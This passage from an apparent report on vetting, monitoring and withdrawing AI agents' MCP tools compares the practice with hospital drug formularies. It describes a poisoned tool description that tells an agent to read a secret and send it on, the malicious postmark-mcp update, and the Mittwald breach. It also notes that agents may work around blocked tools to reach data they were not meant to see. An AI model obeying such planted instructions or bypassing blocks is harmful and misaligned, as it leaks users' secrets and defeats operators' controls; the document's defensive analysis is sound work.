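In Podala Narasimha's example, an outside developer changes a tool's description months after a company approved the developer's server. The new description tells the agent to read a secret from a configuration file and include it in the next call to that tool. The hash no longer matches, so the gateway quarantines the server. If the gateway failed, two other controls would still help: the agent has no permission to read secrets, and the server can't connect to arbitrary outside addresses. The control on outside connections works only if the company runs the server itself, because a server run by a vendor already has anything the agent sends it.

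The first hash should be taken at approval, as in Podala Narasimha's approach. Metere suggests that a monitoring system record its baseline when it first sees a tool after admission, but if the operator had changed the description since the review, the system would record the altered text as normal. The reviewer should also fetch the tool list with the same permissions that the agents will have, since a server may show different tools to different accounts.

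False alarms are likely to be the main practical difficulty. A developer who corrects a spelling mistake changes the hash, just as an attacker does. If the gateway quarantines a busy server every week over trivial edits, reviewers will start approving changes without reading them. The gateway could instead block only the tool whose description changed, but an operator who has planted instructions in one description may also have altered the code behind the other tools. Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of how often quarantines would occur or how many would be justified.

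An entirely new tool is easier to handle, because a closed list of permitted tools already blocks it.

### Changed behavior behind an unchanged description

A hash of a tool's description doesn't reveal changes to the code behind it. If the operator of the order-lookup tool started saving every order number it received but kept the description "returns the status and delivery date of an order", the hash would still match every day.

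If the company runs the software, a fingerprint of the whole package closes most of this gap, because any change to the code changes the fingerprint. For a vendor's server, the company can only observe what the tool does. It could run a test with a known answer, such as having an agent look up the same invented order every morning and alerting the catalog owner if the result is unexpected. For an email tool, the company could send a test message and check its email service's log for recipients that nobody entered.

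These tests are worth having but easy to evade, because an operator can treat a test account differently from a real one, and a tool that returns the right answer may still copy the request elsewhere. Podala Narasimha would use logs to compare each agent's activity with its normal pattern, but Errico and colleagues caution that logs may not reveal an attack that resembles ordinary use. It is safest to assume that some changes will go unnoticed, which is a good reason to give a hosted tool little data.

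### postmark-mcp: a bad update in 2025

One well-documented hidden change was in an unofficial email server for Postmark, which began secretly copying messages to an outsider. Koi, the security company that discovered it, says the developer copied code from Postmark's official project and published it as `postmark-mcp` on the package site npm. By Koi's count, 15 versions worked as advertised before the change.

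The developer released version 1.0.16 on September 17, 2025, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*. The hidden copying took one new line of code. Koi says nothing else changed, so a hash of the tool's description would still have matched. Pinning wouldn't have helped a company that first installed the package on September 18, because it would have pinned the malicious code.

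Koi's monitoring software flagged the new version, and Koi's researchers found the line. The public vulnerability database OSV published a record of the malicious package, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), on September 26, so someone had identified the problem within nine days. Koi says its software caught the change as soon as it appeared, but it gives no date, and it sells that software.

Koi asked the developer for an explanation and got no reply. The developer then deleted the package from npm, which stopped new installations, but installed copies kept sending mail to the same address. Nobody could disable them all remotely, so each organization had to find and uninstall its own copies. An employee who looked for the package on npm afterwards would have found it missing, with no warning that the copy on their laptop was dangerous. The OSV record is more useful for finding dangerous copies, because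 a company's software can compare it with a list of what is installed.

The messages themselves could contain password resets and access keys, so the developer didn't need to steal anyone's email password. Koi advised users to replace any credentials that had passed through email while the malicious version was running, and to search their email logs for the attacker's address. Invoices and internal memos that had already been exposed stayed exposed even after users replaced their credentials.

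The number of victims is uncertain. Koi assumed that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, or about 300 organizations. It also assumed that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day, which would mean 3,000 to 15,000 copied messages daily. ThaiCERT puts the total at 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared, barely more than Koi's figure for one week. That total may also include repeated downloads by the same user, so Koi's estimate could easily be too high.

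### Mittwald: a hosted server in 2026

Mittwald, a German company that hosts websites, had an MCP server through which customers' AI assistants could manage their accounts. In this case the attacker broke into an honest company's server. David (2026), in *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach*, gives the company's own timeline:

- October 21: The attacker first tests a flaw in the MCP server.
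- From October 23: He behaves like an ordinary customer, registers test accounts and tries simple attacks.
- October 27: He registers another account and exploits the flaw five minutes later.
- November 4: Mittwald notices unusual behavior, locks the attacker's first account, identifies the MCP server as the way in and switches it off. Customers' websites stay online.
- November 5: Mittwald blocks the projects that show traces of the attacker, disables logins to its control panel, mStudio, and shuts off SSH, a way to operate a server remotely. It also brings in outside investigators and informs the authorities.
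- November 6: Investigators have examined the MCP server and 56 compromised customer projects. Repeated scans find no others.
- November 7: Customers get mStudio and SSH access back, but some websites stay blocked as a precaution.

Detection came eight days after the successful attack and two weeks after the first test. Mittwald's managing director said that only seconds passed between some of the attacker's steps, and took this as a sign that the attacker was using AI. Martin (2026), in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host*, points out that ordinary scripts are fast too. An attacker who moves this quickly, with or without AI, leaves no time to hold a meeting before responding.

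The attacker took session tokens, which prove to a service that a user has already logged in. Each token let its holder enter mStudio without a password and gave them the customer's rights, including access to all the customer's projects. Switching off the MCP server didn't invalidate the stolen tokens, so Mittwald also had to revoke all tokens. As a precaution, it blocked customers' API keys (codes that let other software use an account). Mittwald then introduced passkeys, a safer way to log in, but a passkey wouldn't stop someone who already holds a valid session token.

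Mittwald treats all data from October 27 onward as compromised, although it has found no sign that anyone has published it. Cornelißen (2026), in *Mittwald*, advised all customers who had used the MCP server since that date to renew their keys, SSH access and other credentials.

A second attack came in the night before November 12, less than a week after access was restored, and Mittwald shut down mStudio, SSH and its customer center again. Martin had reported on November 9 that it was unclear whether the original flaw was in Mittwald's own code or in the open-source MCP software it used. If the flaw was in the shared software, other companies' servers could have it too, so switching hosts wouldn't necessarily have made a customer safer.

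### When to suspend, and who may do it alone

The following procedure for withdrawing a tool draws on these cases and on hospital practice, but nobody has tested it as a whole. It separates suspension, which is quick and reversible, from withdrawal, which removes the tool from the catalog. The person who suspects a problem shouldn't have to prove it before suspending the tool.

| Trigger | First response | Who can order it |
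|---|---|---|
| A public record lists the installed version as malicious, or the vendor reports a breach | Suspend the server and revoke its credentials | Anyone on security duty |
| A tool's description changes | Block it until someone has read the new text | The gateway, automatically |
| Unexplained recipients, new destinations or a burst of refused calls | Suspend the server and investigate | Anyone on security duty, or the catalog owner |
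| A known flaw with no sign of an attack | Install a reviewed fix, and suspend the server if the fix is late | The catalog owner |
| Poor results, or no use for months | Remove the tool after giving notice | The catalog owner, or the committee for tools it approved |

The case for letting one person suspend a tool is that a mistake usually costs little. If C is the cost of suspending a harmless tool, L the loss from leaving a compromised one running, and p the chance that the tool is compromised, suspension is worthwhile when

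p × L > C

Suppose a day without the order-lookup server costs $2,000 in extra staff time and a serious leak would cost $500,000. The company should then suspend the server if the chance of a compromise is above 0.4%. A day without a payroll tool would cost far more, so the person on duty should want better evidence before suspending it, or be able to call someone senior at any hour.

Whoever suspends a tool should tell the catalog owner the same day and the committee at its next meeting, as hospitals do with urgent changes during a shortage. The committee can then lift the suspension or make it permanent. It shouldn't punish anyone for a reasonable false alarm, because the next person to notice something odd would then wait to suspend a tool.

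### Cutting access and replacing credentials

Removing a tool from the catalog may leave copies of it running and its credentials valid. Podala Narasimha describes a "kill switch" for a misbehaving agent, a single rehearsed action that revokes the agent's identity, stops its processes, cuts its network connections and ends its sessions at the gateway. The same action would work for a tool server that the company runs. For a vendor's server, the company can block calls at the gateway and then revoke the vendor's access in every system the tool could reach.

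The staff handling the incident need a list of the credentials the tool held, such as the session tokens at Mittwald, and a list of those that passed through it, such as the passwords in emails sent through `postmark-mcp`. The reduced order-lookup server would need little work because it holds one account, which can read a table of order numbers, statuses and delivery dates, and no passwords pass through it. The original version had full access to the live database and would have required a much longer investigation.

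A 2026 breach shows what can happen when a company stops an attack but overlooks stolen access tokens. Securonix (2026) reports that malware infected an employee's computer at the AI company Context.ai in February. In March, Context.ai found and blocked unauthorized access to its cloud systems but didn't realize that the attackers had also taken OAuth tokens, which let one service act in a user's account at another without the password. According to Trend Micro, the attackers used the tokens to get into the internal systems of Vercel, a website hosting company, and exposed settings from some of its customers' projects. Vercel disclosed the breach on April 19.

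In principle, Vercel didn't have to wait for Context.ai to finish its investigation. A customer that hears of a break-in at a tool's vendor can revoke the vendor's tokens immediately and issue new ones if the vendor turns out to be safe. Most users would notice only that they had to reconnect their accounts. The catalog should therefore record which tokens each tool holds and where to revoke them, because finding this out during an incident is slow. Being able to find every use of a credential quickly and replace exposed credentials also earns the top revocation score in the custody model.

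Staff should save the logs and a copy of the suspect software before deleting anything. Without them, the company may not be able to tell which messages an attacker copied or which customers it must inform.

### A substitute, notice and conditions for return

When a tool is suspended, the task still needs doing, and an agent may look for another way to do it. Errico and colleagues list repeated attempts to get around a blocked operation among the risks of agents. For example, an agent that can no longer look up an order might search old emails for the delivery date and give a customer outdated information. The agent needs an instruction to use a particular substitute or to pass the question to a person.

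Hospitals' plans for drug shortages are a good model for this. The committee names suitable alternatives, decides who should get the remaining supply and finds ways to use less of it. Staff can then add warnings to the electronic health record, block orders for the scarce drug and set up orders for the replacement. When a committee withdraws a drug permanently, someone also has to remove it from the hospital's treatment guidelines.

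When the company approves an important tool, it could also name a substitute to use if the tool is suspended. The substitute might be another approved tool, a read-only version of the same one, or the manual method staff used before. The support team, for example, would go back to copying order numbers by hand, which is tedious but safe for a few days. Hurriedly connecting an unreviewed server could replace one bad tool with another. The substitute should also not share the weakness that caused the suspension, which could happen if both servers were built on the same faulty software.

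The notice to users can be short. It should name the tool and the affected versions, and say when the tool was suspended, what to use instead and what users must do themselves, such as uninstalling a local copy or changing a password. It should give the dates between which data may have leaked. Mittwald emailed each affected customer. A company in the same position may also have to tell its own clients, and its lawyers should know the deadlines for doing so before an incident occurs.

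The company should restore the tool only once it knows what went wrong and someone other than the vendor has confirmed the fix. It should also have reviewed the new version, recorded new fingerprints, and checked that all the tokens were issued after the repair. Mittwald's second shutdown is a good argument for restoring tools in stages. The company could restore the order-lookup server for one team first and have someone read its logs every day for two weeks.

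Some tools shouldn't return. No repair would justify trusting the publisher of `postmark-mcp` again, although the company could consider Postmark's official server as a new request. A tool suspended over a spelling correction to its description can return as soon as someone has read the new version.

### How this differs from a drug recall

A US drug recall usually starts with the manufacturer, which identifies the affected lots so that pharmacies can take them off the shelves. Shortages and tool withdrawals work differently.

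| | Drug recall | Drug shortage | Tool withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts it | A fault, often in particular lots | Too little supply | A malicious change, a flaw, a breach or a suspicion |
| What has to stop | Dispensing the affected lots | Use in patients who could take something else | Calls to the tool, installed copies and valid credentials |
| How staff find it | Lot numbers and pharmacy records | Stock levels | Catalog entries, version numbers and scans of computers |
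| What replaces it | Sound lots or another manufacturer's product | Alternatives that the committee has chosen | An approved tool or manual work |
| What remains | Doses that patients have taken or have at home | Patients on a less suitable drug | Copied data and any credentials that staff missed |

Drug recalls are the better model for tracing. A company that records tool versions and fingerprints can find the affected computers, just as a pharmacy can use lot numbers to find the affected boxes. Tools that employees installed without approval won't be in those records, so the company has to scan its computers for them.

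A hosted tool is easier to withdraw than a drug because its operator can stop it for every customer at once, as Mittwald did on November 4. But customers can't control when the operator acts. An agency that used Mittwald's server had no obvious way to detect the attack during the eight days before the shutdown, though it could have limited the damage beforehand by connecting its AI assistant through an account with access to only one project.

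## Whether a restricted list does good

Reviewing, restricting and withdrawing tools takes a lot of staff time, which is worthwhile only if the organization ends up better off than it would with an open list. Researchers have studied whether restricted lists of drugs do good since at least the early 1990s, but most experiments on agents date from 2025 and 2026. The drug studies mainly measure costs and health, while the agent experiments mainly measure whether an agent finishes its task and how much that costs. The agent experiments therefore don't directly address the leaks and break-ins that worry tool reviewers most.

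### Hospital lists and the rest of the bill

Sloan and colleagues (1993), in *Hospital drug formularies and use of hospital services*, combined a survey of hospitals' drug policies with records of patients discharged in Washington State in 1989. Restricting the available drugs lowered pharmacy charges, but other charges tended to rise and offset the saving. Across all the diseases studied, restriction had no effect on total charges.

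In hospitals that limited the number of drugs in a category, total charges fell for patients with asthma or gastrointestinal disease, rose for patients with cardiovascular disease, and didn't change for patients with infections. One possible reason is that some conditions have several drugs that work about equally well, while a heart patient on a second-choice drug may need more tests or a longer stay. Sloan and colleagues concluded that across-the-board restrictions don't save money, although restrictions on particular categories may.

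The data are old and cover one state in one year, and hospitals with strict lists may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their bills. The study also measured what hospitals billed, which can be far from what the care cost. Even so, it is a good reason not to judge a list by the pharmacy's budget alone.

The evidence on antibiotics is much stronger. In 2017 Cochrane, an international organization that reviews medical evidence, published *Improving how physicians working in hospital settings prescribe antibiotics*, which covered 221 studies, including 58 randomized trials. The review sorted the hospitals' methods into restriction and enablement. Restriction means rules that limit what a doctor can do, such as requiring a specialist to approve certain antibiotics. Enablement means advice or feedback that helps the doctor prescribe well, such as a pharmacist showing doctors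 how their prescribing compares with the hospital's policy.

In 29 trials, mostly of enablement, the share of patients whose treatment followed the hospital's policy rose from 43% to 58%. The average length of antibiotic treatment also fell by about two days, from 11 days. Patients were no more likely to die (11% died in both groups), and they probably went home about a day earlier. Many of the trials had a high risk of bias, but the main results were similar when Cochrane used only the better ones.

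Restriction worked too. The evidence comes largely from studies that followed prescribing before and after a new rule. Of the 29 such studies that included a restriction, 13 combined it with enablement, and the combination had a larger effect than restriction alone. Feedback probably made enablement more effective, but only 4 of 23 enablement trials used it.

Seven studies, only one of them randomized, raised concerns that restrictive rules delayed treatment and damaged trust between infection specialists and the doctors treating the patients. Cochrane rates this evidence as low-certainty and asks for more research on the unintended effects of restriction. It judges that no more trials are needed on whether these programs reduce unnecessary antibiotic use.

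The evidence is weakest on whether these programs protect other patients from infection. In seven studies, infections with *Clostridium difficile*, a bacterium that often spreads in hospitals after antibiotic use, fell by a median of 49%. For resistant bacteria, the results ranged from large falls to increases. Cochrane considered both sets of results too uncertain for a reliable estimate. Tool reviewers have a similar problem, because counting how often people follow a policy is much easier than measuring the rare harm it should prevent.

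Most of these programs govern how doctors use antibiotics the hospital already has, so they are better evidence about conditions of use than about the decision to put a drug on the list.

### Insurers' restrictions and the trouble with counting

Insurers restrict drugs mainly through prior authorization and step therapy, which requires a patient to try a cheaper drug first. *The Effect of Formulary Restrictions on Patient and Payer Outcomes* (Park, Raza and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 59 US studies of the two methods. Drug use fell in more than 90% of the measurements, as insurers intended. The studies also reported 164 other outcomes, such as patients' health, hospital visits and costs. Of these, 50.6% were unfavorable, 40.2% favorable and 9.1% neutral.

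Lower drug spending often didn't mean lower spending overall. Only 4 of the 20 studies that also measured medical or total costs found that both pharmacy and total costs fell. In one study that Park and colleagues cite, patients subject to step therapy for antidepressants had 17% more hospital admissions and 37% more emergency room visits.

Novartis, a drugmaker, funded the review and employed all five of its authors. Restrictions reduce drugmakers' sales, so the company had an interest in a result unfavorable to restrictions. The counts may still be right, but this interest is a reason to look at how the reviewers made them.

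The balance of favorable and unfavorable outcomes depends heavily on how outcomes are classified and which ones are included. Park and colleagues counted an outcome as favorable or unfavorable even when it wasn't statistically significant. If only the significant ones counted, 47 outcomes (29%) would be unfavorable, 33 (20%) favorable, and the remaining 84 (51%) would show no clear effect. Of the 66 outcomes they counted as favorable, 35 were lower pharmacy costs, so a reviewer who thought those too obvious to include would have reported a much less favorable balance.

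Happe and colleagues (2014), in *A systematic literature review assessing the directional impact*, had earlier counted 262 outcomes in 93 studies. They classed 49.6% as negative, almost the same share as in the later review, but they treated results that weren't significant as neutral. About 60% of their studies concerned cost sharing, in which patients pay part of the price, rather than limits on what the list contains. Nearly half of the outcomes (120) measured whether patients kept taking their medicine, and 82 of those were negative. Of the other 142, 48 (34%) were negative.

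Even with consistent rules, counting favorable and unfavorable outcomes ignores the size of each effect. Suppose a restriction saves an insurer $1 million on drugs but adds $50,000 in hospital admissions, $30,000 in clinic visits and $20,000 in emergency care. The count is three unfavorable outcomes to one favorable, although the insurer saves $900,000 overall. With different figures, most outcomes could be favorable even though the restriction did great harm.

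Counting also gives a small, careless study the same weight as a large, careful one, and a study that reports ten related outcomes is counted ten times. The labels can also be doubtful. Park and colleagues acknowledge that more clinic visits could be a good sign if patients with a chronic disease are getting proper monitoring.

Chambers and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of formulary drug exclusion policies on patients and healthcare costs*, looked at insurers that removed drugs from their lists altogether, which is closer to refusing a tool. They counted policies instead of separate outcomes, so a study didn't get more weight for measuring more outcomes. Of 21 policies with results for patients, 6 helped them, 6 harmed them and 9 made no difference. Of 19 with results for overall costs, 14 reduced them and 4 increased them. These results are more encouraging, though they are still counts.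 The insurers excluded drugs they considered of low value, so the results don't show that excluding drugs at random would be safe.

### A disputed study and a better one

The best-known claim that restricted lists backfire comes from Horn's study in the 1990s. According to Managed Care, the study followed 12,997 patients with asthma, ear infections, arthritis, ulcers or high blood pressure at six health maintenance organizations for a year. Five of the organizations restricted their formularies to differing degrees, and the sixth had none.

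The National Pharmaceutical Council, a research group supported by drug companies, summarizes the results of Horn, Sharkey and colleagues in *Intended and Unintended Consequences of HMO Cost Containment Strategies*. Patients at HMOs with stricter drug lists visited doctors and emergency rooms more often, were hospitalized more often, and got more prescriptions at a higher total cost. Under the most severe restrictions, patients often used twice as much health care as those at the HMO with no drug list. The pattern held for all five diseases after the researchers adjusted for severity of illness and other cost controls.

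The Academy of Managed Care Pharmacy objected that the study didn't examine patients' outcomes and couldn't establish cause and effect. It called the lack of a baseline the study's "greatest flaw", since nobody knew how much care patients had used before the formularies existed. The academy represents people who run formularies, but its objection is sound. The 12,997 patients make the study look larger than it is, because it compared only six organizations and only one had an open list. Anything unusual about that organization could have produced much of the result.

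Managed Care also reports a survey of 200 primary care physicians, paid for by the Tennessee Medical Association, in which 95% said a pharmacist or insurer had advised them to change a prescription. Of those, 66% said patients had side effects after the switch. The survey made no comparison with the original drug, which might have caused side effects too. Reports from staff that an approved tool "doesn't work as well" have the same weakness unless someone tries both tools on the same tasks.

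Medicare's assignment of low-income patients to drug plans allows a much fairer comparison. *Impact of Formulary Restrictions on Medication Use and Costs* (Shen and colleagues, 2017) covers patients whom Medicare assigned to a plan at random because they hadn't chosen one. These patients paid the same small copayments in every plan, so the researchers could separate the effect of the list from the effect of price. The table compares plans that restricted the main brand-name drugs in each group with plans that didn't.

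| Drugs | Patients | Change in generics' share of use | Change in cost per prescription | Change in days covered by medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes pills | 28,082 | +3.0 points | −$10.80 | +0.4 points, not significant |
| Statins, for cholesterol | 53,864 | +14.9 points | −$29.60 | −0.9 points, not significant |
| A group of blood pressure drugs | 57,289 | +15.0 points | −$27.20 | −1.3 points |

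Patients mostly switched to similar drugs and continued treatment. For example, use of the brand-name statin rosuvastatin averaged 35 days a year in unrestricted plans and 9 days in restricted ones, while use of four generic statins was higher in the restricted plans.

A plausible reason for the smaller change in diabetes is that the restricted drugs included a newer class, the DPP-4 inhibitors, that had no generic version at the time. Patients who couldn't easily get these drugs didn't take more of the older alternatives. A restriction can shift people to a substitute only if a good one exists.

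Shen and colleagues didn't measure hospital stays or health, so the patients on generics could have done better or worse. Medicare also randomized people to whole plans, which may have differed in other ways, though the researchers adjusted for some of these differences. The charitable foundation of the US drugmakers' trade association paid for the study but had no role in it. Drugmakers would not have wanted this result, so bias in their favor is less of a concern.

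Substitutes may also help explain why the effects vary so much between drugs. *The Impact of Changes to the Payment Restrictions*, a study of China's national drug list, reviews research from several countries. Restrictions on common stomach medicines and anti-inflammatory painkillers reduced prescriptions and saved money. Restrictions on newer antipsychotics changed which drugs patients took but didn't reduce drug spending, and patients used other health services more. The review also links delays in special authorization to higher risks of readmission and death.

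More recent reviews have not settled the matter. *A systematic umbrella review of the association of prescription drug insurance*, from 2022, summarizes earlier reviews but covers insurance and cost sharing, not restricted lists. It also criticizes some of those reviews for not setting a plan in advance or formally checking the quality of the studies they included.

### How many tools an agent should see

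Researchers can test directly how the number of tools affects an agent by giving the same model the same tasks and changing only that number. This doesn't test whether anyone chose the tools well. It also doesn't test the length of the approved list, because an organization can approve a thousand tools but show an agent only ten.

*MCPVerse* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave models 250 tasks, such as searching for flights or editing files, that required real tools. Each model first got only the tools a task needed, then more than 220, then more than 550 if it could handle that many. *EarthVerse* (2026) ran a similar test on scientific work about the Earth and natural hazards. It started with six general tools, including search and a way to run Python code, and added specialist ones.

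*Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026) added artificial distractors to a working list. *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) tested lists of up to 2,000 tools, but on only ten tasks. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) measured how long a model took to choose a tool and fill in its inputs.

| Experiment | Model | Tools offered | Tasks completed or answers correct | Cost or speed |
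|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | Claude 4 Sonnet | Only those needed; 220+; 550+ | 62.3%; 62.4%; 44.2% | Definitions take about 44,000 tokens at 220+ and 140,000 at 550+ |
| Lei and colleagues | Qwen3-235B-2507 | Only those needed; 220+; 550+ | 44.8%; 53.2%; 31.6% | Same definitions |
| *EarthVerse* | One agent at medium reasoning | 6; 170 | 9.8 points lower with 170 | 19% more tokens with 170 |
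| *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* | Qwen2.5-7B | 15; 120 | 67.7%; 50.8% | Longer prompts |
| *Beyond Plain MCP* | Qwen3.8-27B | 42; 200; 2,000 | 90%; 90%; could not run | 87,460 and 163,969 tokens per task |
| *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* | Qwen3-MAX | 120; 180 | The model increasingly called no tool at all | Over 100 seconds; over 200 seconds |

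Very long lists hurt performance in most of these experiments, but performance didn't fall steadily with each added tool. Claude 4 Sonnet did as well with more than 220 tools as with only the ones it needed, and Qwen3-235B-2507 did better with the longer list. The decline in *EarthVerse* was uneven too. *MCPAgentBench* (2025) found only a slight decline for three large models, one of which improved a little when the list grew from 10 tools to 20. Little evidence therefore supports a fixed limit such as "no more than 50 tools per agent".

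Having similar tools is probably a bigger problem than having many. *EarthVerse* attributes the lower scores to specialist tools that analyzed the same data in similar ways but made different assumptions about units or how to combine measurements. An agent that forgot why it had chosen one method could then treat another method's results as comparable. A company with two order-lookup tools, one that counts canceled orders and one that doesn't, could have the same problem even with only ten tools in its catalog.

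Some dramatic figures on long tool lists need careful interpretation. *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing* (2026) cites earlier tests in which performance dropped by 7% to 85% with 49 to 741 tools. In *MCPVerse*, GPT-5's score fell from 68.1% to 23.4% when the list grew, but a workaround probably caused much of that decline. The model's interface accepted at most 128 tools, so Lei and colleagues described the tools in the prompt instead. With the same workaround, Claude 4 Sonnet completed 15.1% of tasks, compared with 62.4% on the same list without it.

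*OSWorld-MCP* reports that Claude 4 Sonnet was much less accurate on tasks where more tools were available. Those tasks were also more complex, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a long tool list from that of a hard task.

More tools sometimes help because an agent that gets stuck can try another route. In an example from Lei and colleagues, Claude had only the necessary tools, entered text in a field that needed a true-or-false value, got an authorization error, and gave up. With the longer list, it made the same mistake but switched to a general tool for fetching data and finished the task. That counted as a success in the benchmark, but it would be less acceptable at a company where the error meant that the agent wasn't supposed to see the data.

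### Searching for tools on demand

With on-demand search, an agent can start with a search function and perhaps a list of tool names in its prompt, instead of the whole catalog. It then searches for the tools it needs and receives the full definitions of only the best matches.

AI companies' own tests suggest that tool search can remove much of the penalty. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that search raised accuracy on a large tool library from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4, and from 79.5% to 88.1% for the newer Opus 4.5. It also cut the tokens in use before the agent started work from about 77,000 to 8,700. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-5.4* (March 2026) that search cut total tokens by 47% on 250 tasks with 36 tool servers, without changing accuracy. The smaller gain for Opus 4.5 and the lack of one for GPT-5.4 fit the idea that newer models cope better with long lists. If so, cost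 may become the main reason to keep lists short.

Partee, Stevens and colleagues (2026) make a more detailed comparison in *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents*. They work for Arcade, a company that connects agents to tools and sells tool search, and the paper describes Arcade's own system. They gave agents office tasks in applications such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce, with the same 100 tools either listed in full or available through search.

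| Agent and model | Tasks completed with search | Tasks completed with the full list | Change in input tokens | Change in total bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, gpt-5.6-luna | 276 of 327 | 273 of 327 | −17.2% | −5.5% (from −12.0% to +1.3%) |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 5 | 74 of 81 | 76 of 81 | −39.6% | −21.8% (from −28.9% to −10.9%) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. Search made no real difference to completion, and the combined bill fell by 13.6%. For Codex alone, the saving could have been due to chance. In the Claude Code tests, the search system also kept very large results out of the conversation. The biggest saving, 40%, came from tasks with such results, so some of it may not have come from search.

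The bill fell much less than the token count because a repeated list of tools is mostly text that the model has recently processed, and AI companies charge only about a tenth of the normal price for that text. A vendor's advertised 40% reduction in tokens therefore won't cut the bill by 40%.

Search can also increase input. Tasks with one search used 28% less input than with the full list, but tasks with three searches used 32% more. For short lookups with 8 to 37 tools available, search increased input by 22%. Partee and colleagues estimate that below about 25 to 28 tools, listing them all uses less input than search. Arcade's customers typically start an agent with 30 tools, so many of them would gain little from search.

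An agent that has to search for its tools can't use one that the search misses. When Lei and colleagues had models search for servers instead of showing them the list of more than 220 tools, the share of tasks completed fell from 52.1% to 39.8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and from 53.2% to 39.4% for Qwen3-235B-2507. Their search was fairly crude, since it matched only descriptions of whole servers and returned the closest five.

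Newer systems can still fail in the same way. One design in *Beyond Plain MCP* selected a few candidate tools before the agent started. With 2,000 tools to choose from, it found only 44% of the tools needed, and the agent completed 40% of its tasks, at almost four minutes each. Limiting how long the agent kept trying after a miss raised completion to 90% and cut the time to 16 seconds. Code mode, in which the model writes code to call tools, also reached 90%, with fewer tokens. There were only ten tasks, so a single task changes the completion rate by ten percentage points, and only the largest of these differences mean much.

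A company that uses tool search still needs to decide first which tools an agent may use, and can then let the agent search within that list. Arcade's system ranks only tools that the organization has already allowed for the agent, and it checks the user's consent again before each call. Letting an agent search a public directory of hundreds of thousands of unreviewed tools would also keep its prompt short, but would provide no protection.

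### The right tools and the wrong ones

Whether removing a tool does harm depends on what the agent used it for. *Eta Given Delta* (Iskandar and Gamez, 2026) tested this on 25 tasks in which an agent had to find and fix a software fault. The agent could read the system's logs, the developers' chat messages and their list of planned work.

| Tools available | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
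| Logs, chat and planned work | 8 of 25 | 9 of 25 |
| Logs only | 9 of 25 | 9 of 25 |
| None of the three | 6 of 25 | 5 of 25 |

Removing the chat and the work list made almost no difference, but removing the logs as well reduced the number of tasks solved. The differences were only a few tasks, so they could partly be due to chance, although both models showed the same pattern. A company can still use the method, removing one tool at a time from a test agent to see whether its results get worse. It would have to check different kinds of work separately, since the chat messages might be essential for another job.

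*Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* used software to trim the list based on an earlier round of requests. Qwen2.5-7B got 50.8% right with all 120 tools and 59.8% with the 43 that the software kept, which recovered about half the accuracy it had lost when the list grew from the original 15. Qwen3.5-9B also did better with about seven selected tools than with the full list, at every list size tested up to 240 tools. Both models are small, and stronger ones may gain much less.

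An unnecessary tool can also increase costs without making a visible difference to the work. *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026) compared sessions in which Claude Opus 4.7 wrote software with and without a tool for testing the result through screenshots. The typical score was essentially the same, but with the tool, the model reread two to three times as much earlier text because the screenshots stayed in the conversation, and the sessions cost more. The study was observational and had only six sessions for each setup.

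An unreliable tool can make a capable model less accurate. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) gave four models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) 90 questions, first without any tool and then with unreliable search results. When a model had answered correctly by itself and then saw a wrong answer in the results, it switched to the wrong answer in 33% to 40% of cases, so the problem is not limited to small or old models. Each model answered each question only once in each setting, and the estimates are rough. The experiment is still a good argument for checking a tool's accuracy before approving it, because the agent may not notice when the tool is wrong.

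### Whether review prevents incidents

None of these experiments measured whether reviewing tools before admitting them reduces leaks, break-ins or damage to records. They show that a bad tool can do harm, which is a reason to look for bad tools, but reviewers might miss most of them. Even a careful reviewer would probably have approved `postmark-mcp` before its malicious update.

A direct test would be difficult because serious incidents are rare. Suppose that 2% of companies without a review process have a serious tool incident each year, and that a review process halves this to 1%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, the number of companies needed in each group is roughly

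n = 7.84 × [0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99] ÷ (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

The study would need about 4,600 companies, half of which would have to go without reviews for a year. The incident rates are invented, but any rates this low would require a very large study. Comparing companies that already review tools with companies that don't would be easier but much less reliable, because companies that review tools probably do other things to prevent incidents and may also notice more of the incidents they have.

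A single company can more easily test its reviewers. Its security team could hide 20 faulty servers among ordinary requests, some with planted instructions and some with excessive access, and count how many the reviewers catch. If they caught 12, the estimated detection rate would be 60%, with a plausible range of about 39% to 78%. The team should also count how many sound and useful servers the reviewers refuse, since a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every faulty one. A low detection rate would be a clear reason to change the reviews, though the test wouldn't show how many incidents they prevent.

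### What carries over from drugs to tools

Insurers restricted drugs mainly to save money in 48 of the 59 studies that Park and colleagues reviewed, while companies restrict tools largely for security. A finding that drug restrictions don't reduce total costs is therefore no argument against blocking a tool that could delete customer records, though it is a better argument against removing a safe tool only because its subscription looks expensive.

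Agents, like patients, can turn to a substitute when a list restricts what they use. Medicare patients switched to generics where good ones existed, and the software agents lost little when they could read the logs but not the chat. But agents also find substitutes that nobody planned. The agents in *OSWorld-MCP*, for example, could click through programs on a screen when they had no special tools. A company that blocks the tool for deleting orders but leaves the agent logged in to the order website may only have made the deletion slower. Before blocking a tool, a reviewer should ask what the agent will do instead and whether that is safer.

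Savings from restricting an agent's tools can also be offset by costs elsewhere, although the amounts will differ from those in hospitals. In the earlier invented example, going without the order-lookup server would cost the support team $2,000 a day, or $40,000 over a month of 20 working days. If dropping the server saved $3,000 a month in fees and model usage, the software budget would look better, but the company would lose $37,000 a month overall. Pharmacy budgets in the Washington hospitals may have looked better in the same way.

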